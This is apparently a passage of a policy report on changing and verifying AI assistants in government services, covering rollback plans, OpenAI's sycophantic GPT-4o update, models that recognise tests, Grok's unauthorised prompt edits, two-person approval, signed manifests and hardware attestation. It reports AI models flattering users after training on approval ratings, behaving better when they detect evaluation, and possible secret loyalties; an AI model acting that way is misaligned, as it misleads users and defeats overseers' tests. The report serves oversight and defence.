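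The agency should decide in advance what would make it stop, because people who have spent three weeks on a new version will be tempted to explain away a bad result. This schedule fits the 30-day overlap:

| Days | Step | Stop or roll back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Freeze the old version and compare both on the test questions | Accuracy is more than two points below the version first approved, or refusals clearly rise in any group |
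| 11–19 | Run the new version unseen on real questions | It does clearly worse on real questions than the old version |
| 20 | Head of the programme office decides | – |
| 21–23 | Release to 5% of residents | 5 or more of about 75 conversations end in a wrongful refusal |
| 24–26 | Release to 25% | 14 or more of about 375 do |
| 27 | Release to everyone | Either earlier limit is passed on later samples of the same size |

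A single answer that reveals another resident's details should stop the release at any stage. The limit of 5 in 75 would cause a false alarm less than 2% of the time if the true rate were still 2%. It would catch a 10% rate almost nine times in ten, but a 5% rate only about a third of the time. The limit of 14 in 375 would catch a 5% rate about nine times in ten.

The platform team's duty manager can order a rollback as an emergency change, and should rehearse the rollback before day 21. The team must restore the old model and prompt together, because the new prompt may suit only the new model. It should keep the corrected web pages, because restoring the whole frozen copy would give residents last month's income limits.

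### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI took many of these steps in April 2025 and still released a model that it had to withdraw. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two post-mortems.

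The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

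Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do and did not check whether the model flattered ordinary people. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

Only the experts who chatted with the model before launch had doubts. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None named sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. Yet the company's own specification for its models has an entire section against it, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025).

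OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company was trying not to cause new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that 500 million people used the product each week.

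A larger trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and, along with other measures, to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on such a test however many people took part.

OpenAI's decision to release the new version despite a vague warning that it felt different was less careless than it looks in hindsight. New models often feel different, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But OpenAI could have tested the warning by showing the old and new versions the same bad plans and counting how often each one praised them.

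OpenAI has since added a check for sycophancy to its release tests and promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update properly because it expected the change to be subtle.

The benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. Residents will probably give a thumbs-up to an assistant that wrongly tells them they qualify, because they may not learn of the error until the agency asks for the money back. Ratings can alert the team to a problem, but a good rating shouldn't count towards approval. If a caseworker who tries the new version says its answers sound too certain, the team should write 50 questions about borderline incomes and run them before day 20.

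### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did this, as Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

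A model's ability to recognise a test probably matters less for a question about income limits than for a test of whether it will break rules when nobody is watching. Still, a question written by staff looks different from one a member of the public types on a phone, and a model might answer the staff question more carefully. Shadow running is an agency's best defence, because the new version gets the same messages as the old one and nothing in them suggests a test.

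The team can also compare the two sets of results. If the new version gets 1% of the staff's questions wrong but 4% of the real ones, the agency should rely on the second figure. The real questions may be harder, and the old version's results on both sets would help the team check this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has a section on a related method, which forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's programming agent.

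### When the old version disappears

Rollback works only while the old model still exists. Two of the main government cloud services set these terms:

| Service | How long a model stays | Notice of retirement | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Government | 18 months from its commercial launch | At least 60 days, with a second warning at 30 | Requests fail, or Microsoft upgrades the deployment |
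| Amazon Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | At least 12 months | At least 6 months, with possible price rises after 3 | Requests fail |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since then | Until the earliest date on the model's information page, if it has one | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail |

On Azure Government, the 18 months start when commercial customers get the model. If it reaches the government cloud six months later, agencies have only a year to use it. The replacement becomes available there about 30 days before the old model retires, and Microsoft postpones the retirement if the overlap would be shorter. Customers can't ask for any other extension, and Microsoft may give less notice if a model has a security or compliance problem.

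Under the 30-day schedule, the benefits agency could roll back for only three days after the full release. OpenAI needed two days to recognise the GPT-4o problem even though it had hundreds of millions of users, and an agency with 500 conversations a day could easily need longer. The agency should therefore start testing earlier. Microsoft offers the replacement in its commercial cloud about 90 days before the old version is retired, so the team could run its written questions there, without residents' data, and keep the period when both versions are available in the government cloud for the later steps.

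An agency must first check that it is testing the model it will receive. When one version of GPT-4o retired on 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved standard commercial deployments to GPT-5.1 but moved those in the government cloud to GPT-4.1, where a matching service existed. An agency moving to GPT-4.1 therefore couldn't have relied on a commercial customer's tests of GPT-5.1.

Amazon's terms look more generous. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* shows that customers in its two US government regions learned on 10 March 2026 that Claude 3 Haiku would end on 10 September. Amazon also withdrew the version of Claude Sonnet 4 listed in GOV.UK Chat's record from more than 20 regions on 14 October, four months after the date for Anthropic's own service. But the AWS page also shows that in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, Claude 3 Haiku ended only 34 days after it entered its retirement period.

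Another Amazon rule could prevent a rollback. AWS's *Model lifecycle* says that once a model enters its retirement period, existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. An agency that moved every resident to the new version might find a fault three weeks later and be unable to go back. To prevent this, the team can send the old version a few test questions every day. Once Amazon withdraws the old model, the agency needs another fallback, either a second model that has passed the same tests or the phone line.

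### The Pentagon's 30-day target

The Department of War wants to change models much faster. Its AI strategy is the memorandum of 9 January 2026 that also demanded "any lawful use" terms. In it, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and AI Office to work with vendors so that troops could have the latest models within 30 days of public release. The Department also made the ability to meet this deadline a primary criterion for buying models.

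The memorandum requires the Department to eliminate "blockers" in test and evaluation, among other areas, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment".

The Department has good reason to want more speed. Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its Top Secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Under Azure Government's current terms, a model that arrived so late would be due for retirement the same day. In June 2026, the newest OpenAI model on Microsoft's retirement schedule for Azure Government still dated from November 2025.

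The Department's 30-day target resembles the 30-day side-by-side evaluation that GSA proposed for major versions, but it leaves much less time for testing. It starts at public release and must also cover delivery, security approval and integration. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days before it delivered its final report, which covered only biological risks. If the Department did a similar study first, starting on release day, it would have 12 days left for everything else, including the tests it already runs on each new Claude model.

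The Department could gain time by testing before the public release, as SecureBio did, and make early access a condition of purchase. It could also give the new model to a small share of users by day 30 and keep its own copy of the old one running until the comparison was finished. The memorandum doesn't forbid that, but it says the Department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", so an officer who wanted to keep the old copy might have to argue for it.

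## Requiring two people to approve a change

In May and July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted offensive political material on the social network X. Both times, xAI blamed the model's instructions, not its weights.

The first episode began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when somebody edited the bot's system prompt to require a particular response on a political topic. People who asked about something as dull as business software got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's statement, in which xAI called the edit unauthorised and admitted that somebody had got round its review process for prompt changes. It didn't name the person or explain how they did it. (Grok's own replies blamed a "rogue employee", but a model can't see who edits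 its prompt.)

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

A similar edit in February had made Grok briefly censor sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. *14 posts tagged “grok”*, by the programmer Willison, quotes a deleted post in which Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it.

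The July failure came through different code, which ran before the bot's instructions reached the model. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated this code, and the update attached a set of instructions that the company had stopped using. One told the model that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reply "just like a human". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, 16 hours after the update.

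By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but the lines it blamed had never appeared in the published history. Willison had studied the published version and guessed that two other lines were responsible. He concluded that xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged it to make the public copy update automatically.

### What a second person would have caught

Two-person approval means that no one can put a change live alone. xAI had a review process in May, but somebody could bypass it. If the servers had loaded only prompts with two recorded approvals, the editor would have needed a willing colleague at three in the morning. A lone employee probably couldn't have found one, though a senior manager might have. A second reviewer of the well-meant February edit might have pointed out what it would do.

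The rule would probably not have stopped the July update. A second engineer would have seen a code change that may not have included the harmful sentences, because they were left over from an earlier version. To catch the fault, the reviewer would have needed to see the complete text the model would receive, before and after the update. Even that might not have been enough, since xAI's engineers had to run experiments to find out which lines caused the problem.

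xAI also had release tests. The full statement, which the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* reproduces, describes how the company tests a new model alone and then again with the bot's prompt and tools. xAI did not explain whether the July update went through those tests or whether anybody reviewed it. It deleted the old instructions, replayed the posts that had triggered the bad replies, and added more monitoring and checks before release.

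Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it was credulous to blame a prompt at all, because a small prompt change can't make other companies' models racist. If he is right, careful approval of prompts is a poor substitute for a model that resists bad prompts.

Neither incident involved a government system, and xAI reported that the July fault affected no other service that used Grok. But on 14 July, six days after xAI switched off the bot, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI and three competitors. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that on the same day xAI announced a new government division and a place on GSA's purchasing schedule.

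One planned government partnership with xAI collapsed because of the July incident, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. But by September, GSA (2025) was offering Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each until March 2027. Senator Warren's office's *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems* cites February 2026 press reports of a deal covering classified systems and of alarm about Grok inside government agencies.

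Grok joined GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for more than three million people, on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, a rating for environments that store and process sensitive unclassified data. An agency would still have to ask xAI who can edit the prompt and whether the servers enforce the review that somebody bypassed in May.

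### From missile crews to system administrators

The American military developed the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical parts, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their launch keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

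The National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator, leaked its documents in 2013. Administrators can often read files unrelated to their work because they maintain the machines that store those files. That June, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would apply the rule to system administrators. He later planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90%. In 2016, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

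The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, calls the rule dual authorization. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* applies it to powerful commands and, in control CM-5(4), to changes in a system's components. Two qualified people must approve and implement such a change. Both need the expertise to judge whether it correctly carries out what the organisation approved, so a manager who can't read the configuration file would not qualify.

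NIST's control CM-5(4) has a blank where each organisation lists the components the control covers. An agency could list its firewall and database, leave out the system prompt, and still report that it uses dual authorization. The benefits agency should list the prompt, the model version, the routing rules, the filters, the calculator's thresholds and the code that assembles all of these.

CM-5(4) also appears to be optional. Open Security Architecture's *CM-05 Access Restrictions for Change* does not mark it as part of any of NIST's standard sets of controls for low, moderate and high-impact systems. A contractor could therefore meet the strictest standard set and still let one engineer change a prompt alone, unless the contract specifically requires CM-5(4).

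Software companies have a more detailed version in SLSA, an industry framework for protecting code from tampering. At the highest of the four levels in SLSA's *Source*, two trusted people must agree to every change in a protected branch, the copy of the code from which a company typically builds its product. They must approve the final version, so an engineer can't get approval and then add a line. The system must also clearly show reviewers the result of accepting the change. For a prompt, that should mean showing the assembled text, which a reviewer needed to see in July.

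SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI agent doesn't count as one. If an agent at the integrator proposes a prompt edit and one engineer approves it, only one person has agreed, and a second engineer would have to review it too. SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that copies code between repositories, but only if no single person can influence how the robot works. An AI agent that takes instructions from one engineer doesn't meet that condition.

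These protections cover only what is in the code repository. If the agency's staff can edit the prompt in a text box on an administration page, the new text goes live without passing through the repository. An administrator who can switch off the review rule can also make changes alone. SLSA deals with this by requiring continuous enforcement. If somebody disables the rule for an hour, the organisation has to start a new record of enforcement.

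### Theft and alteration

AI developers have published rules that require two people to approve access to their model weights, mostly to prevent theft. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its measures included two-party authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, needed approval from more than one person.

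Someone stealing a model has to read its weights and get them out of the building. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Copying it out at one megabyte a second would take more than two days, which gives a security team time to notice. Someone altering a government's assistant doesn't need to take anything out. An instruction not to discuss appeals is less than 100 bytes long, and switching to another model version may change only a few characters.

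Reading the weights and changing them also require different permissions. The machines that answer questions have to read the weights all day, but hardly anyone needs to overwrite them. A developer could require two approvals for every download and still let one engineer switch the service to a different set of weights. A public body that uses an openly published model doesn't need to worry about theft, because anyone can download the weights, but it has as much reason as any other public body to worry about alteration.

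The benefits agency should therefore ask its suppliers which actions their two-person rules cover. A rule about "access to weights" might cover copying them, replacing them or both, and it almost certainly doesn't cover changes to the integrator's prompt.

### The arithmetic of twenty people

Suppose that 20 people at the integrator and the agency can each change the benefits assistant alone, and that each has a 1% chance of abusing that access over the life of the contract. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them will is:

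1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18.2%

A two-person rule means that an abuser needs an accomplice. The chance that at least two of the 20 are willing is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 1.7%

So the rule cuts the risk by a factor of about eleven. Even the 1.7% assumes that two willing people find each other. If exactly two of the 20 are willing and the software picks the reviewer at random, one who makes an attempt has a 1 in 19 chance of getting the other as reviewer, and an honest reviewer may report it. NIST suggests rotating the approvers for much the same reason.

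Shortening the list also helps. With five people instead of 20, the chance of at least one abuser is 4.9%, and the chance of at least two is 0.1%.

This calculation is wrong if the same cause can influence everyone at once. Suppose that nobody would abuse their access on their own initiative, but there is a 2% chance that the agency's director will order an improper change, and each person has a 50% chance of going along with it. Each person's risk is still 1%. But if the order comes, at least two of the 20 will almost certainly obey. The chance of abuse is therefore about 2% whether one person or two must approve a change, so requiring a second approval barely reduces the risk.

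Most organisations presumably face both kinds of risk. Combining the two examples gives a 19.8% chance of abuse if one person can act alone and 3.7% if two must agree. The rule is still well worth having, but with it in place, the director's order accounts for more than half of the remaining risk.

Routine has a similar effect, even when the reviewer means no harm. An engineer who approves 50 harmless changes a month soon learns to approve everything. If reviewers approve 90% of changes without reading them, and each abuser tries once, the chance that a bad change gets through is about 16.5%, hardly better than with no second person. An agency can measure this problem by adding some deliberately bad edits to the review queue and blocking them from going live. If reviewers approve four out of 20, the agency knows that its rule gives less protection than it appears to.

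The approval tiers help by keeping minor corrections away from senior people. But a rules specialist who corrects a benefit rate alone can make a mistake, so a colleague should compare the figure with the official table, which takes a minute and doesn't require a meeting.

### Who should hold the keys

Software can enforce the rule with cryptographic keys. Each approver signs the new configuration, and the assistant loads it only if it has the required signatures. The rule then depends on who holds the keys. In the benefits example, the integrator holds the vendor's key because it controls most of the configuration.

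| Arrangement | Who can make a change | Who can veto it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys at the vendor | Two of its employees | Either employee, but not the agency | One manager can pressure both |
| One at the vendor, one at the agency | The two together | Either | Each can block the other's urgent fix |
| Any two of vendor, agency and independent body | Any pair | Nobody alone | Two can overrule the third |

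Requiring two of the vendor's employees to approve a change would protect the agency from a rogue engineer, but it wouldn't give the agency any authority over changes. xAI promised checks of this kind. They might stop an employee acting alone from editing Grok's prompt, but a government customer would have no say if the company's leaders wanted the edit.

If the integrator and the agency each hold one of the two keys needed to approve a change, each has a veto. The integrator can't shorten the assistant's answers without the agency's consent, and the programme office can't quietly remove the advice about appeals. But the integrator could abuse its veto. In a payment dispute, it might refuse to sign a corrected income limit, so residents would keep getting the wrong figure. The contract should require the integrator to sign factual corrections within one business day, and let the agency make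 them alone if the integrator misses that deadline.

Emil Michael complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. Requiring a vendor's approval for changes to a model would give the vendor much less power than that. The vendor could refuse to help alter the model, but it couldn't stop officers from using a version they had already accepted.

Adding a third keyholder while still requiring only two approvals makes it easier to act when somebody is away. If each keyholder has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, two keyholders will both be available 81% of the time, while at least two out of three will be available 97% of the time. The third keyholder also makes the system somewhat less secure. If each has an independent 1% chance of approving something improper, the chance of getting two improper approvals rises from 0.01% with two keyholders to 0.03% with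 three.

The more serious problem is that any two key holders can overrule the third. The integrator and the independent body could change what the agency tells residents about its own programme, even though the agency is answerable for it. An agency can prevent this by requiring its own key and one of the other two for every change.

For most changes to the benefits assistant, approval from the integrator and the agency is enough. Instructions that keep residents from learning about their rights should also require an independent signature, because the agency may want such an instruction and the integrator depends on the agency for its fees. The state's ombudsman would be a good choice, but not the state auditor, who may later have to investigate the approval. NIST makes a similar separation between staff who control access and staff who control the audit records.

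None of these arrangements can cover the parts of a shared online service that the developer controls. For those parts, the agency still has to rely on notice of changes and its own tests.

### Acting alone in an emergency

A strict two-person rule can do harm when a change is urgent. NIST warns organisations to consider this risk where public safety requires an immediate response. It has a separate control for an audited override, which lets named roles bypass the usual restrictions under conditions set in advance.

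In an emergency, the benefits agency could let the duty manager act alone to switch the assistant off or return to a configuration that two people have already approved, because neither step introduces new wording. Any new instruction would still need approval from a second person, who could be on call at home. Residents can't use the assistant while it is off, so the manager should have to record a reason for switching it off.

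At 500 conversations a day, a two-hour wait for the second person affects about 42 residents. A badly written emergency edit that nobody checks from Friday evening to Monday morning could affect more than 1,200. The wait is usually the smaller risk, but a fault that reveals residents' personal details shouldn't continue for two hours. In that case, the duty manager should switch the assistant off first, then work on the repair with a colleague.

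The xAI case suggests that approval is rarely the slowest step. The company noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but didn't disable the bot until the afternoon. Requiring a second person to approve the shutdown might have added a few minutes.

Security fixes from the integrator can follow the same pattern. If the fix changes only the software's defences, two of the integrator's engineers can approve it and the agency can review it afterwards. If it also changes a filter or the prompt, the agency's on-call manager should approve it before it goes live.

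Staff may start to call ordinary changes emergencies because the override is quicker. Each use of the override should alert someone who can't edit the assistant, and the agency should count the uses each month. If ten out of 50 changes are labelled emergencies, either the assistant has serious problems or staff are avoiding normal approval.

### When the danger is the person in charge

A two-person rule depends on the organisation's leaders wanting it to work. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a leader's own control of AI could endanger a democracy. In the past, anyone who seized power needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems do that work and obey only the leader, the leader no longer needs their cooperation. They also warn of secret loyalties, which a developer could train into a model without its users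 knowing, and of a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. They recommend dividing control over such systems among several parties.

The same mechanism could work on a much smaller scale in a benefits office. A director who wanted 1,000 caseworkers to stop telling people about appeals would have to send them an instruction, and some would object. One would probably give it to a newspaper. With an AI assistant, the director needs only one person to add a line to the prompt. Requiring two people to approve the change makes it a little more likely that someone will object, especially if one of them doesn't work for the director.

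One good reply to this argument is that elected leaders are supposed to control the government, and a company or an unelected ombudsman with a veto could block a policy that people voted for. The Department of War makes a version of this point about Anthropic. The reply is strong for policy decisions but much weaker for secret changes. A governor who wants the assistant to stop discussing appeals can issue a public order and defend it in court. The keyholders should then check that the order is genuine and lawful and that the edit matches it, but they shouldn't be able to refuse because they dislike the policy.

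AI systems don't yet run most of the state. Soldiers, judges and civil servants can still refuse orders, and a benefits chatbot wouldn't help anyone plan a coup. But it took only one presidential directive for GSA to suspend Anthropic's models on USAi. It would be sensible to divide control before governments rely on AI for policing or military command, because a leader who already has sole control will have little reason to give it up.

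A harder objection is that two-person rules do not restrain the person at the top. Two officers must turn the keys in a missile control centre, but the US president can order the launch alone. A leader can also dismiss a keyholder who refuses and appoint another. To prevent this, the independent keyholder would need a fixed term and legal protection from dismissal, and the agency would have to announce any replacement publicly. Even then, a leader with the legislature's support could change the law.

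Giving the vendor sole control would only move the problem to the vendor. Davidson and colleagues worry as much about the heads of AI companies as about heads of state. In July 2025, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said in order to align with them. xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning and added a line to the prompt to stop it. If xAI's account is right, the behavior did not come from a proposed change that a second person could have refused.

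## Proving which model and prompt are running

Two approvals provide little protection if the server then runs a different configuration. xAI published Grok's prompts after the May 2025 incident, yet in July the bot received instructions that had never appeared in the published history. Someone outside the integrator should be able to confirm that the configuration now used to answer residents is the one the approvers accepted.

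### A fingerprint for every part

The integrator starts by computing a hash of every file in the configuration. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. If a manager changes one word of the system prompt, the new hash looks nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different prompt with the same hash. Even a 200-gigabyte model takes only 100 seconds to hash on a machine that reads two gigabytes a second.

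The hashes then go into a manifest, a list that covers the whole configuration. The invented benefits assistant might have this one:

| Part | Entry in the manifest | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of each file, or only a version name if the cloud operator gives no hash | Developer or cloud operator |
| Fine-tune | Hash of the file | Integrator |
| System prompt | Hash of the complete assembled instructions, without the resident's question | Integrator |
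| Filters | Hash of the assistant's own rules, and the settings of the cloud's default filter | Integrator and cloud operator |
| Tools | Hashes of the calculator's code and its table of income limits | Integrator and programme office |
| Routing and settings | Hash of the settings file | Integrator |
| Surrounding software | Hash of the finished program | Integrator |
| Retrieval corpus | The key that must sign each version of the corpus | Agency |

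A manifest proves nothing about the parts it leaves out. If xAI had hashed only its current prompt file in July, the hash would have matched even though other code attached the old instructions. The table therefore has an entry for the assembled text. Prompts often include values that change, such as the date, so the software should compute this hash before inserting them.

At this stage the agency still has to trust whoever computed the hashes, because an integrator could send an accurate list of hashes for files it doesn't run.

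### Signing the list

The approvers sign the manifest, which ties their decision to those exact files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models this way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in a bundle, such as weights, configuration files and datasets, and carries one signature over the whole list. Approvers can sign a model without repackaging it. According to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the accompanying software first checks the signature, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the signed one.

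A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved these files. The agency must still trust that the signers read what they signed and kept their keys safe. It also has to know whose key it is. OpenSSF's format accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, so somebody who altered a model could sign it again with a new key and produce a valid signature. The agency should collect the approvers' public keys in person or by another separate route, and accept no others. Its server can enforce two-person approval by requiring two signature files over the same manifest.

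### A server that refuses unsigned files

A signature has no effect unless the server checks it. Before loading a new configuration, the assistant's loading program should verify the signatures, recompute the hashes and stop if any check fails.

American security standards already have controls for this. NIST's SI-7(15) requires cryptographic checks on chosen software before installation, and STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it under the high-impact baseline. FedRAMP's requirements for high-impact services also include CM-14, which prohibits installing unsigned components. According to Cloudaware's *CM-14 Signed Components (H)*, a provider without signatures may use hashes instead. Hashes are weaker if they are stored next to the file, because someone who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

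Both controls, like NIST's two-person control, leave each organisation to decide which components they cover. They also concern installation, and a manager who adds a line to the prompt in a text box may not think of that as installing anything. The benefits agency should therefore explicitly list the prompt as a covered component.

An old configuration can also have valid signatures. Somebody could reload last year's manifest, and the assistant would go back to last year's income limits without failing any checks. Each manifest therefore needs a version number and an expiry date, and the server should reject older versions except those on a short list that the duty manager may roll back to.

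This check stops a stray edit from reaching residents, but an administrator who controls the server could still replace the loading program with one that skips the check.

### From the reviewed source to the running program

Reviewers read source code, but the server runs a program that other software has built from that code. A malicious or broken build could add something that no reviewer saw. SLSA, the framework whose source rules require two reviewers at the top level, has separate levels for builds. At Build level 1, the producer supplies provenance, a record of how it built the program, which helps to catch mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service, which guards against tampering during the build.

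Signed provenance would link the program on the benefits assistant's server to the exact code version that two people approved, but the agency would still have to trust the build service.

Provenance is less informative for model weights than for code. An engineer can often rebuild a program from the same code and compare the results, but nobody outside the developer can repeat a large training run to check the weights. In NIST's guidance for AI developers, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this difficulty and advise organisations to secure the parts they can cover fully and document those they can't.

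Their guidance also recommends hashing or signing models and their components, and signing changes to models. It tells organisations to check the integrity and provenance of any model they acquire before using it. But it excludes deployment and operation, when someone might edit a prompt or switch a model version.

An AI bill of materials lists what an AI system is made of. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on its minimum contents, which include the name, version, producer and hash of each model, the system's components and the date of its latest update (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Whoever writes the list should sign it with an algorithm that a body such as NIST has approved. An agency would be wise to keep old lists in a form that it can sign again, in case a signing algorithm becomes less secure.

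The bill of materials helps an agency find which of its systems contain a model that turns out to be faulty. It is much weaker than the signed manifest as proof of what is running. Its nine system properties and thirteen model properties include no separate entry for the system prompt. A supplier could also deliver an accurate list in May and change the system in June. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that companies consider contracts that require the list to be updated promptly when a model, dataset or component changes.

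Nothing yet links all these documents automatically. In a public project discussion, a developer who posts as ralphbean asked whether a model's signature should also cover the hashes of its provenance record and bill of materials. It probably should, because otherwise somebody could attach a reassuring bill of materials to the wrong model.

### Making the hardware report what it loaded

Attestation can detect when an administrator has replaced the loading program. Some processors contain a private key that software can't copy. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes where later software can't rewrite them. The agency's monitoring program sends the machine a random number. The processor signs the number together with the stored hashes, and the monitoring program compares the hashes with the approved manifest. Because the number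 is new each time, the integrator can't resend an earlier report that passed.

Processors built for confidential computing also encrypt the running program's memory, so the cloud operator can't easily read or alter it. The startup hashes normally cover the software but not the model, so the loading program has to hash the weights and the prompt and add the results to the report. The agency can rely on those results because the report shows which loading program produced them.

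The security firm Trail of Bits built an attack called Sleepy Pickle, which swaps a model's weights as the software loads them. If an approved file already contained code like that, its hash would still match, but the model in memory would be a different one. File formats that can't carry executable code largely prevent this.

An integrator could also keep one machine running the approved model and prompt for inspections and use another to answer residents. To prevent this, each attested machine includes a public key in its report, and the agency's website uses that key to encrypt every question so that only a machine with an acceptable report can decrypt it.

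The agency now depends much less on the people who run the servers and more on the company that made the processor. It has to trust that the company has protected its signing keys and avoided serious flaws in the chip.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-documented service that combines these steps is a consumer one. Private Cloud Compute runs models that are too large for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens:

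1. Apple signs each software release and publishes its hashes in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. The server loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. The model files have the same protection against alteration as the system software.
3. The server's hardware attests to the code that it is running.
4. The user's device compares the report with the public log. If they match, it encrypts the request for that server. If they don't, it sends nothing.

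The fourth step makes this much stronger than an annual audit, because the device rejects an unlisted release before the server receives any data. The log also makes it hard to secretly give one person an altered version, since that version would have to be listed publicly.

Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for testing the log's consistency, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who runs code on the service that the attestation doesn't cover. But it may publish the software as late as 90 days after the log entry, so a release could be in use for that long before anyone outside has examined it. The research tools also run only demonstration models, so researchers can't use them to find out how the real ones behave.

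Apple alone decides what to sign for Private Cloud Compute. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) praised the design but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. In June 2026 Apple announced it was extending the service to Google's data centres, with hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises attestation based on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the machines. In July, InfoQ (2026) described the expansion as a preview, with an updated security guide due later in the year.

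flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that without a reproducible build, one that anybody can repeat from the source code with an identical result, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what runs. The objection is fair but narrower than it sounds. Apple releases the finished programs as well as some of the source, and outsiders can match those programs to the log. What they can't confirm is that the readable source produced them.

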